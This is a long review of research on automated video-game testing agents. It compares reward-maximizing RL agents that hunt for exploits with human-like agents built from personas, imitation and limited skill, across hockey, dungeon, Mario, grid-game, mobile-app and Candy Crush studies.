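Even so, the 20 agents found only two ways to score, in runs that lasted 16 to 152 minutes. Nine took a snapshot, a quick forehand shot, from the left side of the goal, and eleven took a backhand shot from the right. A bonus for varied actions evidently doesn't lead agents to vary their plans. If both patterns were exploits, the developers would probably have to fix the goalkeeper before more runs would reveal a third.

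One possible remedy is to reward agents for reaching unfamiliar states, as the curious version of A2C does. Other EA researchers reward novelty along paths that people have demonstrated. Fuchs and colleagues wanted agents that still scored as often as possible, and they argue that encouraging exploration in general works against this. They took a more direct approach and stopped rewarding strategies that an earlier agent had found.

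### Removing the reward for old strategies

They call the method Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery, or RAID. It trains agents one after another. When the first agent stops improving, or reaches a 90% scoring chance, the researchers let its best version play until it has scored 100 goals. They record the average position of the puck just before the shot and the most common type of shot. This pair, a type $k$ and a position $p$, is the agent's strategy, and it goes on a list $Z$. The next agent starts from scratch and gets a reward only for strategies that are new, meaning that for every earlier strategy $(k', p')$ on the list:

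$$k \neq k' \quad\text{or}\quad \lVert p - p' \rVert > 2 \text{ meters}$$

Suppose the first agent scored with backhands from a certain spot. A second agent gets no reward for scoring with a backhand 1.5 meters from that spot, but it gets the full reward for a backhand 2.5 meters from it or a snapshot from the spot itself. If an agent finishes with a scoring chance below 10%, its strategy is not added to the list, since it may have learned badly and a later agent might do better from the same place.

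The game's developers suggested the distance of 2 meters. RAID is meant for testers who know hockey but not machine learning, and a tester who wants fewer near-duplicates can increase the distance to 4 meters. The list also stays fixed while each agent trains. Some earlier methods learn what counts as different while learning to play, which can make training unstable.

The researchers ran RAID twice. In the first ten iterations of each run, the agents found both patterns from the ordinary runs and eight others. Ten iterations took 14 hours on a single PC. The longer run lasted 30 iterations and 48 hours, and 19 of its agents passed the 10% threshold. New strategies became rare toward the end, with only three in the last eleven iterations.

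The strategies also differed in ways the rule did not require. For example, two agents shot from almost the same spot but skated to it from opposite sides, because one used a backhand and the other a snapshot.

In its first use, RAID found the six strategies that matched exploits human testers already knew. The testers had found these exploits in sessions lasting hours, and they were still in the game because the experiment used an outdated version. EA hasn't revealed them, to avoid helping players use them. The exploits are better evidence than the missing wall in EA's test level because nobody planted them for the experiment. But since they were all known already, the match shows that RAID can find what testers find, not whether it can find what they miss.

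Some agents scored without shooting, which surprised the researchers and exposed a mistake in their program. They had assumed that a goal requires a shot, so the program recorded a strategy only if the agent took one. For goals without a shot, they now use the puck's last position before the goal. This is a small but clear example of Bergdahl and colleagues' argument, since the agents did not start with the assumption that hockey players are supposed to shoot.

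Averaging creates another gap in the rule for what counts as new. If an agent scores equally often from two spots 5 meters apart, the average position is 2.5 meters from each. Both spots are then outside the 2-meter circle, so the next agent can earn the full reward for copying them exactly. Something close to this happened in one iteration, where about a third of the agent's 100 goals fell outside its own circle. Fuchs and colleagues suggest grouping the shots into clusters and recording each cluster separately.

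### Exploits and good hockey

A person still has to separate the exploits from good hockey, but in the long experiment, a reviewer would have had only 19 strategies to judge after two days of unattended computing.

RAID also makes it easier to act on a tester's verdict. With ordinary RL, once a tester decides that the backhand from the right is good hockey, someone must rewrite the reward to exclude it, or the agents will keep finding it. It is very hard to write a general rule that separates exploits from good play because, as Fuchs and colleagues note, exploits are so unusual that people can rarely define them before seeing them. With RAID, the tester only has to add the backhand to the list. The list can also start with moves that the designers want to keep and known exploits that the studio has not yet fixed, so that agents spend their time on something else.

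This works for hockey because a type of shot and a position describe a goal fairly well. The equivalent is much less clear in a role-playing game, where a player might break the economy through a long series of trades. Fuchs and colleagues leave more complex games, including those with several players, to future work.

### Checking a repair

The two experiments ran RAID on the same game with different random starting points, and each found seven strategies in common with the other and an eighth that the other missed. An exploit can therefore disappear from the results even when the game has not changed. If the developers change the goalkeeper to stop an exploit, its absence from a new run of RAID does not prove that the change worked.

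If a run of RAID found a certain exploit a hypothetical 70% of the time, it would miss the exploit 30% of the time after a failed repair, and the developers might wrongly conclude that the repair had worked. Three independent runs would all miss it only about 3% of the time ($0.3^3 = 0.027$). But three runs of ten iterations take 42 hours, and nobody knows the real detection rate in advance.

The developers also can't reliably test whether the exploit still works by rerunning the old agent that used it. RL agents adapt so closely to the game's exact behavior that a slight change in how the goalkeeper moves can make them fail, even if a person could still score in much the same way.

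Fuchs and colleagues therefore leave this job to human testers, who watch the recorded strategy and try to score with it against the new goalkeeper. They can do this only if a person can physically perform the move, so the limits on the sticks and buttons are needed to check repairs as well as to find exploits that customers could use.

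## The case for combining human play with optimization

The hockey agents in EA's *NHL 26* experiment could move the stick no faster than a human thumb can, but they were otherwise free to search for any way to score. Some researchers want to build most testing agents on a similar compromise, in which human play or human limits direct the search toward parts of the game that customers are likely to reach.

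Human play can shape the agent's reward, what it can perceive and do, the paths it searches around, or a separate module that takes over for certain tasks.

### Rewards for different kinds of player

The simplest way to make an optimizer play differently is to change what it gets points for. Holmgård, Green and colleagues (2018) did this in *Automated Playtesting with Procedural Personas through MCTS with Evolved Heuristics*. They built four agents, called procedural personas, for *MiniDungeons 2*, a small turn-based game in which a hero crosses a grid of 10 by 20 tiles toward an exit, past monsters, potions, treasure and traps. The Runner scores for reaching the exit in few steps, the Monster Killer for killing monsters, the Treasure Collector for opening treasure, and the Completionist for anything it kills or collects.

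Each persona is an MCTS agent with its own utility function, a formula that rates how good a position is. This is the Monster Killer's, where $M$ is the share of monsters killed and $E$ measures how close the hero is to the exit:

$$U = 0.7\,M + 0.3\,E$$

A dead hero loses 5 points. The researchers chose the four types from their own experience and intuition as designers.

Standard MCTS played the game badly. It decides which move $i$ to explore next with a rule called UCB1:

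$$\frac{w_i}{n_i} + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln t}{n_i}}$$

Here $w_i$ is the number of wins that began with the move, $n_i$ is the number of times the search has tried it, $t$ is the total number of tries and $c$ is a constant. The first term favors moves that have done well, and the second favors moves that have been tried less often. With this rule, the personas reached the exit in only 9 to 13% of games. Holmgård and colleagues then evolved a replacement rule for each persona. They started with 100 random formulas built from game statistics, such as steps taken and monsters killed, scored them by the persona's utility on six maps, and recombined the best for 100 generations. They tested the evolved rules in 50 games on each of 11 maps, including the six used to evolve them.

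| Persona | Monsters killed | Treasure opened | Potions drunk | Games in which it reached the exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runner | 46% | 10% | 8% | 100% |
| Monster Killer | 67% | 7% | 4% | 73% |
| Treasure Collector | 59% | 35% | 25% | 54% |
| Completionist | 66% | 10% | 8% | 100% |

The designers wanted the Completionist to be a thorough player, but their formula produced something closer to a Runner that fights. It opened no more treasure than the Runner, and its evolved formula subtracts points for opening treasure. According to the researchers, this happened because a map can hold around 20 objects, so using one or two adds less to the score than walking a few steps toward the exit. One object out of 20 is worth 0.035 to the Completionist, while one treasure out of seven is worth 0.1 to the Treasure Collector.

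Personas avoid one inhuman behavior of optimizers, racing to the exit and ignoring the rest of the game. They are still inhuman in other ways, since each persona typically examines two to five million positions per map. A persona also has no incentive to repeat an exploit if its score doesn't count what the exploit produces. For example, if a bug duplicated potions, the Monster Killer might trigger it once by accident and never repeat it.

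When a persona plays badly, it can also be hard to tell whether the level or the persona is at fault. The Treasure Collector collected less on maps with more walls (a correlation of −0.69 over the 11 maps), and Holmgård and colleagues suggest that a designer might respond with more open areas and fewer winding corridors. But they add that this persona seems to handle winding corridors poorly. On one map, it and the Monster Killer wandered and then stalled until the five-minute time limit in every game. If people have no trouble with those corridors, the designer would be changing the level to suit the agent. The experiment included no human players, so it can't show whether they do. The researchers propose comparing personas with recordings of human play, or using inverse reinforcement learning to infer the utilities from players.

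Real players also change goals partway through a game. *Automated Video Game Testing Using Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Arıyürek, 2022) replaces the fixed persona with a "developing persona" whose goals can change as it plays, and reports that this gives better insight into how different players would play. It also adds a method that, like RAID, makes RL agents look for alternative ways to reach the same objective.

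### One agent with adjustable style

Training a separate agent for each persona is expensive, and few customers are pure treasure collectors. In 2021, three researchers from Ubisoft and Sorbonne University presented an agent called CARI in *Configurable Agent With Reward As Input*. In simplified form, its reward is a weighted sum of several things that a player might care about:

$$R_w(s,a) = \sum_i w_i\, r_i(s,a)$$

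The policy takes the weights $w$ as input along with the state, so it is $\pi(a \mid s, w)$ rather than $\pi(a \mid s)$. A single training process covers a range of weights. A designer could then get a play style that favors fighting but includes some exploring by setting those weights to 0.8 and 0.2, for example, without further training. The researchers report that CARI can also outperform separately trained agents at the extreme styles those agents were built for.

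However, as *UBCL* (2025) points out, nothing in this method links the reward weights to human data, which makes it hard to reproduce a particular human style. A studio may know that its customers spend a third of their time fighting, but not which weight would make the agent do the same. To deal with this, the same three researchers later built CARMI (Le Pelletier de Woillemont et al.), which gives the agent relative measures of play as input instead of reward weights and uses human data as the reference.

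*Adversarial Imitation Learning On Aggregated Data* (2023) compares CARMI with real players and with a newer agent, AILAD. AILAD learns from aggregated data, such as the average share of health that enemies lost, rather than from move-by-move recordings. This is useful early in production, when playtests yield little data and usually only in aggregated form. AILAD's play was closer to the players' than CARMI's was, even on measures left out of its training. It took almost as much health from enemies as the players did, but its win rate did not match theirs. The researchers think that adding measures of defensive play might fix this.

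Rewarding an agent for matching players' averages also discourages some exploits. If a bug lets the agent kill every enemy at once, using it would push the agent's damage far above the human average, so the agent would lose reward and learn to avoid the bug. The reward wouldn't penalize an exploit that doesn't affect any of the measured averages, but it would give the agent no particular reason to seek it out.

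### Clumsy thumbs and limited attention

A second approach keeps the optimizer's goal but restricts its abilities. *Navigation and Exploration in 3D-Game Automated Play Testing* (2020) requires, at a minimum, that a testing agent not teleport or see through solid walls. *Agents for Automated User Experience Testing* (2021) describes agents that also have a limited field of view and a short memory.

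Guzdial, Sturtevant and Li (2016), in *Deep Static and Dynamic Level Analysis*, proposed limiting the agent's timing precision as well. They were trying to predict how hard people would find levels of *Infinite Mario*, a game in which the player runs and jumps past enemies and gaps. They suspected that some of their predictions failed partly because their simulated player was too good. They argue that the difficulty in such games usually lies in pressing the right button at the right time, not in knowing what to do. Their proposed RL agent may therefore jump slightly earlier or later than planned.

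This changes which routes are worth taking. Suppose a path along the ground takes 10 seconds and passes several enemies, while a detour over a platform takes 12 seconds and avoids them. An agent with perfect control takes the ground path. But if mistimed jumps kill the agent on that path 10% of the time, and each death carries a 100-second penalty, the path's expected total rises to $10 + 0.1 \times 100 = 20$ seconds. The agent then takes the platform, as Guzdial and colleagues expect most people would.

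Their agent also has a "focus" action that makes its timing more precise but reduces its reward. If focusing adds a penalty of 5 seconds and cuts the risk of death to 1%, the ground path's total penalty is $10 + 5 + 1 = 16$. That is still worse than taking the platform, but if the level has no platform, it is better than the penalty of 20 without focusing. The agent would therefore focus only where it can't avoid a difficult passage, and the researchers hope that the amount of focus it uses over a level will show where players feel tense. They left evaluating the agent to future work, so the paper doesn't show whether the agent's focus rises where players' tension does.

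Imprecise control would rule out exploits that need perfect timing, as intended. But some players practice one trick for weeks, until their timing is much better than average, and an agent with average timing would not find the exploits they can perform. The agent would also avoid an exploit that usually ends in death, while a player with nothing to lose may try it fifty times.

### Curiosity with a limit

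Even an agent with human hands may not have a human sense of what is worth looking at. RL researchers often give an agent "curiosity" by having it predict what will happen next and rewarding it when the prediction is wrong. The larger the error $P$, the larger the reward, so the agent heads for whatever is strangest. Zhou, Machado and Harteveld (2023), in *Cautious Curiosity*, drew on psychological research suggesting that people lose interest in things that are too unfamiliar. Their curiosity reward rises with the error up to a threshold $\psi$ and then falls. With their scaling factor set to 1, it is:

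$$r = \begin{cases} P & \text{if } P < \psi \\ 2\psi - P & \text{if } P \geq \psi \end{cases}$$

With a threshold of 10, an error of 8 earns 8 points, an error of 15 earns 5, and an error of 25 loses 5. The threshold rises as the agent sees more of the game, so the penalty for strange things gradually shrinks.

Zhou and colleagues trained this agent on the first level of *Super Mario Bros.*, along with an ordinary RL agent and one with unlimited curiosity. The cautious agent stayed on the ground more, while the fully curious one often ran along the tops of the bricks. The cautious agent made an average of 4 mistakes per run, about as many as three average human players (3.67 per run) and more than the ordinary RL agent (1.33) or the fully curious agent (1). But it was faster than the people, using 65 of the level's 400 time units while they used 96.

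One hundred paid viewers then watched 15 one-minute videos, three of each kind of player, and rated each video from 0 (not human at all) to 10 (a real human). The cautious agent's three videos all had a median rating of 7, as did the human players' videos. The fully curious agent's medians were 5, 6 and 4.5, and the ordinary RL agent's were 5, 6 and 7. Viewers often cited mistakes as a sign of a human and fast reactions as a sign of a machine.

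The statistics are less favorable than the medians. The cautious agent did not differ significantly from either the humans or the ordinary RL agent ($p = 0.16$ for both), and the type of player had only a weak effect on the ratings overall. The cautious agent also died near the start of the next three levels, and the researchers did not test whether it finds bugs. It might well find fewer, because an agent that stays on the ground when the bricks are unfamiliar is unlikely to run into a fault above them.

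### Searching near human paths

An agent can use human recordings more directly, as a map of where to search. Sestini, Gisslén and colleagues (2022), in *CCPT*, a paper from EA and the University of Florence, train an agent to explore the surroundings of paths that a person has demonstrated. CCPT stands for curiosity-conditioned proximal trajectories. The agent's reward is:

$$R = \alpha\, r_c + (1-\alpha)\, r_i + r_e$$

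The term $r_e$ rewards the agent for being at the goal. The curiosity reward $r_c$ comes from two neural networks. One has fixed random weights, and the other learns to reproduce its output in every situation the agent visits. The second network makes larger errors in less familiar situations, so the size of its error indicates how new a situation is.

The imitation reward $r_i$ comes from a third network, $D$, which looks at what is around the agent and what the agent does. It learns to output 1 for moves from the demonstrations and −1 for the agent's own:

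$$r_i = \max\left[0,\; 1 - 0.25\,(D - 1)^2\right]$$

A move that the network mistakes for a human one earns 1, and a move that it confidently identifies as the agent's earns nothing.

The weight $\alpha$ is drawn at random between 0 and 1 for each episode, and the agent receives its value, much as CARI receives its reward weights. The agent learns to follow the human path when $\alpha$ is near 0 and to reach the same goal some other way when $\alpha$ is near 1.

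The researchers tried this in a 500-by-500-meter level with moving platforms, elevators and surfaces to climb, where they had planted bugs such as missing collision boxes. They chose four of the hardest places to reach as goals and recorded six demonstrations for each.

| Agent | Different positions visited (millions) | Bugs found | Bugs highlighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCPT, with varying $\alpha$ | 1.91 | 13 | 13 |
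| Fixed equal mix of curiosity and imitation | 1.14 | 7 | 7 |
| Curiosity only | 2.39 | 10 | 3 |
| Imitation only | 0.84 | 1 | 0 |

CCPT visited about 20% fewer positions than pure curiosity but found three more bugs. Among other things, its agents squeezed through a tiny hole in a wall's collision box, climbed over a wall from a prop left beside it, and used a glitch that allowed endless jumps. They learned to use this glitch deliberately, as any reward-maximizing agent would. Varying $\alpha$ mattered a great deal, since the fixed mix had the same components but found only 7 bugs.

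The last column of the table shows how many bugs the system could pick out for a designer. The system takes the runs with $\alpha$ of at least 0.5 that reached the goal, averages the curiosity reward along each, and highlights the runs whose average is above a threshold. The highlighted runs went somewhere unlike the demonstrations. Pure curiosity has no demonstrations to compare with, so its low score is largely a result of how the comparison is set up. As with the hockey agents' strategies, a person still has to decide which of the highlighted routes are faults.

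Human demonstrations keep this agent from spending its time in parts of the map unrelated to the goal. They don't make its movements human, because no term in the reward penalizes humanly impossible reflexes. Sestini and colleagues acknowledge that the agent can also miss bugs too far from the demonstrations. When choosing which runs to highlight, the system considers only those that reach the goal, so it won't highlight a run in which the agent falls into a pit and can't get out, even though many testers are looking for places where players get trapped.

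### Explore first, then imitate

A studio can use separate policies for curiosity and imitation instead of mixing them in one reward. *Inspector* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2022) describes such a system, built at Microsoft. The system takes only the screen as input, so it can test a game without access to the source code. One policy explores the level, using the same kind of curiosity reward as CCPT. When an object detector finds something important nearby, such as a health pack, a second policy takes over for 200 steps and handles the object as a human tester would, and then the first policy resumes exploring.

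The researchers wanted the agent to act like a human around objects because, they say, bugs often occur when players interact with them. They trained the detector to recognize health packs from 20 labeled screenshots, and it found the pack in 7 of 9 new screenshots. For the handling policy, they made 25 recordings of testers circling a health pack to check it from every side. Behavioral cloning on these recordings was enough to make the agent walk the same circle.

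Liu and colleagues tested Inspector on two sample games for the Unreal game engine. In both, the explorer covered more of the map than a human tester did. The explorer also found two potential bugs that nobody had reported before. In one game, the character could stand in midair in a corner after a jump, and in the other it could walk into a rock. The human-like part of the system circled a health pack convincingly but found no bugs, so the experiment doesn't support the claim that imitating testers near objects exposes faults.

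The division of labor also limits what the agent can find when it interacts with objects. An optimizer might discover that jumping onto a health pack at a certain angle throws the character over a wall. Inspector stops optimizing as soon as it recognizes the pack and only imitates the testers, so it probably won't jump on the pack if they never did.

### Neither faithful nor thorough

Supporters of human-like agents can object that these hybrids do not play like people. The standard of skill and style that Zhao and colleagues set may exclude a persona that searches millions of positions, as well as a Mario player that makes as many mistakes as a person but plays at inhuman speed. A hybrid may also be more misleading than a plain optimizer. A designer would not mistake an agent that wins every duel for a human player, but might well assume that real players share a Treasure Collector's apparent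 dislike of corridors.

Holmgård and colleagues reply that personas are a design tool and are meant to be subjective. Before anyone has played a level, designers can use them to see how it plays differently for someone who fights and someone who runs. For this purpose, the differences between personas matter more than whether each persona's numbers match a real group of customers. This answer is reasonable when designers would otherwise have to rely on their imagination, but much weaker when they want to know how many customers will fail a level. In 2026, Luo and colleagues still counted representative automated testing among the less established uses of AI in games.

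Critics object that human guidance brings back the assumptions that hid the bugs. Demonstrators use the door, so the search stays near it. Supporters of hybrids can answer that the guidance is adjustable. A studio can raise CCPT's $\alpha$ to 1 or switch off an agent's timing errors. Sestini and colleagues are also experimenting with a second round of CCPT that uses the suspicious paths from the first round as demonstrations, which would let the search move outward in steps.

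A studio could avoid both objections by running a human-like agent and an optimizer separately. The results would be easier to interpret, because the human-like agent would show what players are likely to encounter and the optimizer would show what is possible. However, the CCPT experiment offers some evidence that a combined agent finds more bugs. Curiosity alone found 10 bugs and imitation alone found 1, so running both separately would have found at most 11, while the combined agent found 13. This may be because the goals were hard to reach, so an agent had to learn most of a human route before it could discover a way to cheat on the last part. But the experiment used one level with planted bugs, and the researchers tested only areas for which they had demonstrations, where their method should do best.

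## Which kind of agent finds more bugs

The imitation agent in EA's CCPT experiment did badly, but it had learned from people demonstrating how to reach a goal rather than looking for faults. Ariyurek and colleagues built human-like agents from recordings of people trying to break the game. Taken together, these agents found at least as many bugs as the agents that used no human data.

### Three games with planted bugs

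The researchers made three small grid games with four levels each. In Game A (6 by 7 squares), the player picks up a key and leaves through a locked door. Game B (8 by 9) adds a fire that the player must put out by pushing a bucket of water into it. In Game C (10 by 11), the key is in two pieces that the player has to push together.

They then planted 45 bugs by deleting, reordering and adding rules in the files that define the games. In one level of Game B, for example, bugs let the player push the bucket onto the key so that the two overlap, or walk through a wall and finish without the key.

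Fifteen people with varying experience of games and testing produced 427 recordings. The researchers explained each game's rules and aim but did not say what to test.

### Goals from the designer's plan

The synthetic agents, which used no human data, took their goals from the designer's plan of the game. The plan is a graph. Its points are stages of the story, such as having the key, and its arrows are the actions that lead from one stage to the next. A program lists every route through the graph. The baseline agent followed only these intended routes.

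Testers also try things that should fail, such as attacking the key or going through the locked door without it. The program therefore copies each route many times and inserts one extra action into each copy. A route with $M$ steps and $K$ possible extra actions gives at most $M \times K + 1$ tests, including the original, so 2 steps and 10 extra actions would give up to 21. Each copy gets only one extra action because a crash would hide anything later actions might have revealed. The method produced 28 tests for Game A, 234 for Game B and 88 for Game C.

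### Goals inferred from testers

To use the recordings in levels with a different layout, the researchers inferred what each tester had been trying to do. Their method, multiple greedy-policy inverse reinforcement learning (MGP-IRL), builds on an existing algorithm that assumes people usually, but not always, choose the action that serves their goals best. If $Q(s,a)$ is the total reward that a person with certain goals can expect after taking action $a$ in situation $s$, the algorithm gives that action the probability:

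$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q(s,a')}}$$

The researchers set $\beta$ to 5, so an action worth 0.2 more than the only alternative has a probability of about 73%. The algorithm looks for the rewards that make the tester's recorded actions as probable as possible.

A single set of rewards rarely explains a whole session, because testers keep changing what they check. MGP-IRL therefore cuts the recording wherever the tester starts doing something different and goes through the pieces in order. It calculates $\kappa_a$, the log-likelihood of the current stretch of play under the rewards that fit it best. Then it adds the next piece, fits the rewards again and calculates the new log-likelihood, $\kappa_b$. The piece joins the current goal if:

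$$\kappa_a - \kappa_b \leq \kappa_T$$

Otherwise, the method closes the current goal and starts another. For example, if adding the new piece lowers the log-likelihood from −4 to −4.8, the drop of 0.8 exceeds a threshold $\kappa_T$ of 0, so the method starts a new goal. With a threshold of 1, it would keep the pieces together.

The researchers describe a tester who attacks some walls on her way to the door, tries the door without the key, and then attacks the key. Attacking the walls and trying the door can belong to one goal, since she attacked the walls as she went. Attacking the key fits that goal poorly, because she could have done it earlier if she had wanted to all along.

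The method also estimates how thorough the tester was. If she attacked 9 of 27 walls, the goal is to attack a third of the walls, which can apply to a level with any number of walls. The human-like agents tested each level using goals learned from the game's other three levels.

The researchers gave both kinds of goals to two kinds of agent, one using MCTS and the other using Sarsa, an RL algorithm that estimates how much reward each action will bring. The test oracle checked each run for violations of the designer's rules, such as a player winning without the key or the character overlapping with a wall.

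### Results in the three games

Arıyürek gives the exact percentages for people and Sarsa agents in a doctoral thesis. The MCTS figures combine the bugs found in five runs.

| Tester | Game A | Game B | Game C |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 15 people combined | 90% | 100% | 90% |
| Average person (95% confidence interval) | 43–56% | 30–46% | 27–44% |
| Human-like goals, Sarsa | 100% | 90% | 70% |
| Synthetic goals, Sarsa | 100% | 76% | 70% |
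| Intended routes only, Sarsa | 30% | 43% | 10% |
| Human-like goals, MCTS | 100% | 90% | 90% |
| Synthetic goals, MCTS | 100% | 76% | 80% |

The percentages fit totals of 10, 21 and 10 different bugs. That makes 41 rather than 45, probably because the researchers counted each repeated bug only once.

With Sarsa, the agents with human-like goals did better only in Game B, where they found 19 bugs and the agent with synthetic goals found 16. This is weak evidence. Even if the human-like agents found every bug the synthetic agent did plus three more, and each of those three was equally likely to be found by either type of agent, all three would go to the same type a quarter of the time. With MCTS, the gap was again three bugs in Game B, and it was one bug in Game C.

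Ariyurek, Betin-Can and Surer (2020), in *Enhancing the Monte Carlo Tree Search Algorithm for Video Game Testing*, tried five versions of MCTS on the same games and bugs, with either 40 or 300 milliseconds to choose each move. According to the results in the thesis, human-like goals had the higher average in 29 of the 30 comparisons between the two kinds of goals, counting each game separately. The advantage evidently doesn't depend on one version of the algorithm, but it might still depend on these particular games, bugs and testers, which were the same every time.

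The human-like results also combine agents modeled on 15 different people, while the synthetic goals all come from the designer's plan. Individually, most of the human-like agents and most of the people found fewer bugs than the synthetic agent. A studio with recordings of only one or two testers might find more bugs with a synthetic agent.

The baseline, which followed the intended routes, found about 13 of the 41 bugs, while the synthetic Sarsa agent, which also tried actions that should fail, found about 33.

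### Why testers found different bugs

The average tester found about half of the bugs in Game A and little more than a third in the other two games, but the testers as a group found nearly all of them. The researchers observed that testers took different paths through the games and so ran into different bugs. In Game B, which has the most complicated plan, the baseline agent found more bugs than half of the testers did. The testers could not see the plan, and they missed some routes that the designer intended.

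The group of 15 testers missed one of the ten bugs in Game A and one of the ten in Game C. If each tester independently had a 35% chance of finding a bug, the chance that all 15 would miss it is only $0.65^{15}$, or about 0.2%. So there must be some things that hardly any tester thinks of trying.

An agent that copies testers closely can overlook the same bugs they do. Game A had fake walls that a player could walk through, and people did not check every wall. One MCTS agent modeled on a single tester found all of the game's bugs, but the Sarsa agent modeled on the same person did not. The researchers found that MCTS, which chooses partly at random, had come across the fake walls by chance in some runs.

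Arıyürek concludes that an agent that behaves more like the original tester does not necessarily find more bugs. The researchers measured resemblance by cross-entropy, which is lower when an agent interacts with the same things about as often as the tester does. In Game C, the human-like Sarsa agents had a cross-entropy of about 0.75 and found 70% of the bugs. One version of MCTS had a much higher cross-entropy, about 1.2, but found roughly 85%.

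Some evidence points in the other direction. The researchers tried three thresholds for splitting recordings into goals, and the Sarsa agents were most human-like and found the most bugs at the lowest one. The researchers attribute this mainly to the shorter goals that a low threshold creates, which are easier for an agent to carry out one at a time.

### Testers are not ordinary players

Both kinds of agent maximized a reward. The human-like agent's reward came from the habits of testers, who were recorded trying to break the games, which most customers don't try to do. The synthetic agent's reward came from a designer's plan, which rewarded it for completing a list of checks, many of them useless for winning. These results therefore don't compare agents that play like customers with agents that chase a high score.

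Imitation could do so much better in the grid game than in the CCPT experiment because the grid-game agents learned from people who attacked keys and walked into walls. In some recordings, testers even exploited the bugs they had found.

An agent that maximized the score might do worse than either kind of test goal. Ariyurek and colleagues warn in their 2020 paper that a game's points and endings can mislead a testing agent, because losing also needs testing. In Game B, an agent rewarded for finishing quickly would gain by using the wall that lets it skip the key, but it would gain nothing by pushing the bucket onto the key, which exposes a bug. An agent modeled on customers might also miss that bug, unless customers often push the bucket the wrong way. The researchers tested neither kind of agent, so these predictions are only guesses.

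The choice of bugs may also have favored the synthetic agent. The researchers planted bugs by changing what happens when two objects interact, and the extra actions in the synthetic tests try these interactions systematically. That is a sensible way to test a grid game, but it would be much less likely to expose a bug that appears only after three hours of play or when two players open the same chest at once.

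### Nine kinds of app tester

The advantage of combining different testers also appears in work on mobile apps. Companies often recruit people online to test apps, and these people test in different ways. Yu, Ling and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce this variety in *Towards Automated Crowdsourced Testing via Personified-LLM* by giving a language model nine tester profiles.

The researchers based the profiles on 1,500 recordings of real testers. They noted whether each person worked methodically or wandered, whether they concentrated on buttons, main functions or text fields, and whether they typed short, long or invalid text. Nine of the 18 possible combinations covered 95.4% of the recordings. They described each of these nine in a prompt and compared the resulting agents with the same system without a profile. Every agent attempted one task in each of 15 apps five times, and each attempt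 lasted 20 minutes.

The agents with profiles each triggered between 29 and 38 crashes, compared with 22 for the agent without one. They also found 11 functional bugs, such as broken workflows or hidden buttons, while the agent without a profile found 3.

However, the 11 functional bugs are the combined total for nine agents with profiles, while the 3 are from a single agent without a profile. Six of the nine did no better individually than the agent without a profile, as one found 2 bugs and five found 3. Of the other three, two found 4 and one found 6. For crashes, Yu and colleagues made a fairer comparison by running the agent without a profile nine times, and the nine agents with profiles together still found substantially more.

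The plain agent varied more between runs than the others, so variation alone doesn't explain the difference. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, its runs of the same task scored 0.31 to 0.7, while most agents with profiles scored around 0.9. The profiles seem to have helped by sending agents in different directions and keeping them going that way.

For example, in one app, if a user changed the type of a switched-off alarm and saved it, the alarm could no longer be turned on or deleted. This bug turned up with only one profile, that of a methodical tester who concentrates on main functions and completes each task. In another app, a long message covered the "Send" button, and all three agents that found this had profiles that favor long text.

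The profiles may have worked simply because they contained good testing advice. "Type invalid text" is useful advice whether or not real testers do it, and Yu and colleagues did not try nine equally varied profiles that were not based on people. Their profiles also describe testers rather than ordinary users. Because the study used apps and had no reward-maximizing agent, a game studio can't use it to decide which kind of agent to choose.

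### Clumsy play and a ghost wall

Celemin's system for exploring game levels provides more evidence that skillful play can get in the way of testing. A well-trained agent steers around obstacles, so it rarely checks whether they are solid. Celemin deliberately makes the agent less skillful in unfamiliar places. For each location, the system calculates a confidence $c$ between 0 and 1, which is high where the agent has already been. The agent follows its trained policy with probability $c$ and otherwise acts at random. It therefore moves efficiently through familiar areas, but in a new area where $c$ is 0.2, four out of five actions are random.

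Celemin tested this in a level with a "ghost wall", which was visible but not solid. The agent went through the wall many more times with the random actions than without them. In a series of one-hour runs, however, the random actions hardly increased the area the agent covered, from 2.43 to 2.52 times that of a simple comparison system. They apparently helped mainly by making the agent do more varied things in the places it visited, which a coverage measure can easily miss.

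But an agent can pass through the same simulated wall many times without finding many bugs, and Celemin did not report how many different bugs were found. He also did not compare imitation with RL as a way to train the policy that moves the character.

### Missing evidence from commercial games

None of these experiments counted the bugs that a score-maximizing agent and an agent modeled on ordinary players each found in the same commercial game. Li and colleagues counted bugs in commercial games, as did Wang and colleagues, but neither team tested an agent modeled on players. No human-like agent searched for the exploits that EA's hockey agents found. Amadori and colleagues tested their imitation agent at Sony but did not count bugs.

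A proper test would give both kinds of agent the same unfinished version of a game and the same amount of time, and developers would confirm each bug without knowing which agent found it. It would also need several different agents of each kind. In the grid games, the average person found at most about half as many bugs as the whole group, so the result of comparing one human-like agent with one optimizer could easily depend on which player the human-like agent imitated.

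## Which kind of agent better predicts real players

Designers can check an agent's forecast of a level's difficulty against what players later do. Makers of mobile puzzle games have the best data for this because they constantly release new levels and record how players do on them. They mainly look at the pass rate, or completion rate, which is roughly the share of attempts at a level that succeed, and the churn rate, which is the share of players who stop playing the game after trying the level.

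An agent might predict these numbers well because it makes the same moves as players, or because it struggles on the same levels despite playing nothing like a person. The second kind of agent would be enough for a designer who only wants to know which levels are too hard.

### Learning from Candy Crush players

Players of *Candy Crush Saga* swap neighboring candies to line up matching ones. The game has more than 18,700 levels, according to Fortune, and its maker, King, both adds new levels and revises old ones.

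In *Human-Like Playtesting with Deep Learning*, Gudmundsson, Eisen and colleagues (2018) trained a convolutional neural network on moves that players had made in *Candy Crush Saga* and its sequel, *Candy Crush Soda Saga*. The network looks for local patterns in the grid and predicts which move a person would most likely make on a given board. An agent can play a new level by following these predictions, and the researchers used its results to estimate how hard the level would be for people. Slides by Asadi (2019), also of King, show a network that gives a probability to each of 144 moves, which are all the possible swaps between neighboring squares on a nine-by-nine board (72 horizontal and 72 vertical).

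The main alternative was MCTS. In his thesis, *Crushing Candy Crush* (2017), Erik Poromaa, one of the researchers on the 2018 study, had used it to predict players' average success rate. Gudmundsson and colleagues found that the imitating network's results correlated more closely with level difficulty than those of MCTS did. They also found that the network needed only a fraction of the computing time, since it evaluates only the current board instead of searching ahead.

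This is the most direct evidence that imitation helps with forecasting. But MCTS is only one kind of optimizer, and without training it may be weak at a game that depends so much on chance. Kristensen and Burelli (2024) also point out, in *Difficulty Modelling in Mobile Puzzle Games*, that the King researchers got more accurate estimates by processing the network's raw statistics further.

A single network also averages out the differences between players. In a thesis written at King, Anghileri (2018) trained separate networks on different groups of players and found that together they predicted success rates better than one network imitating the average player.

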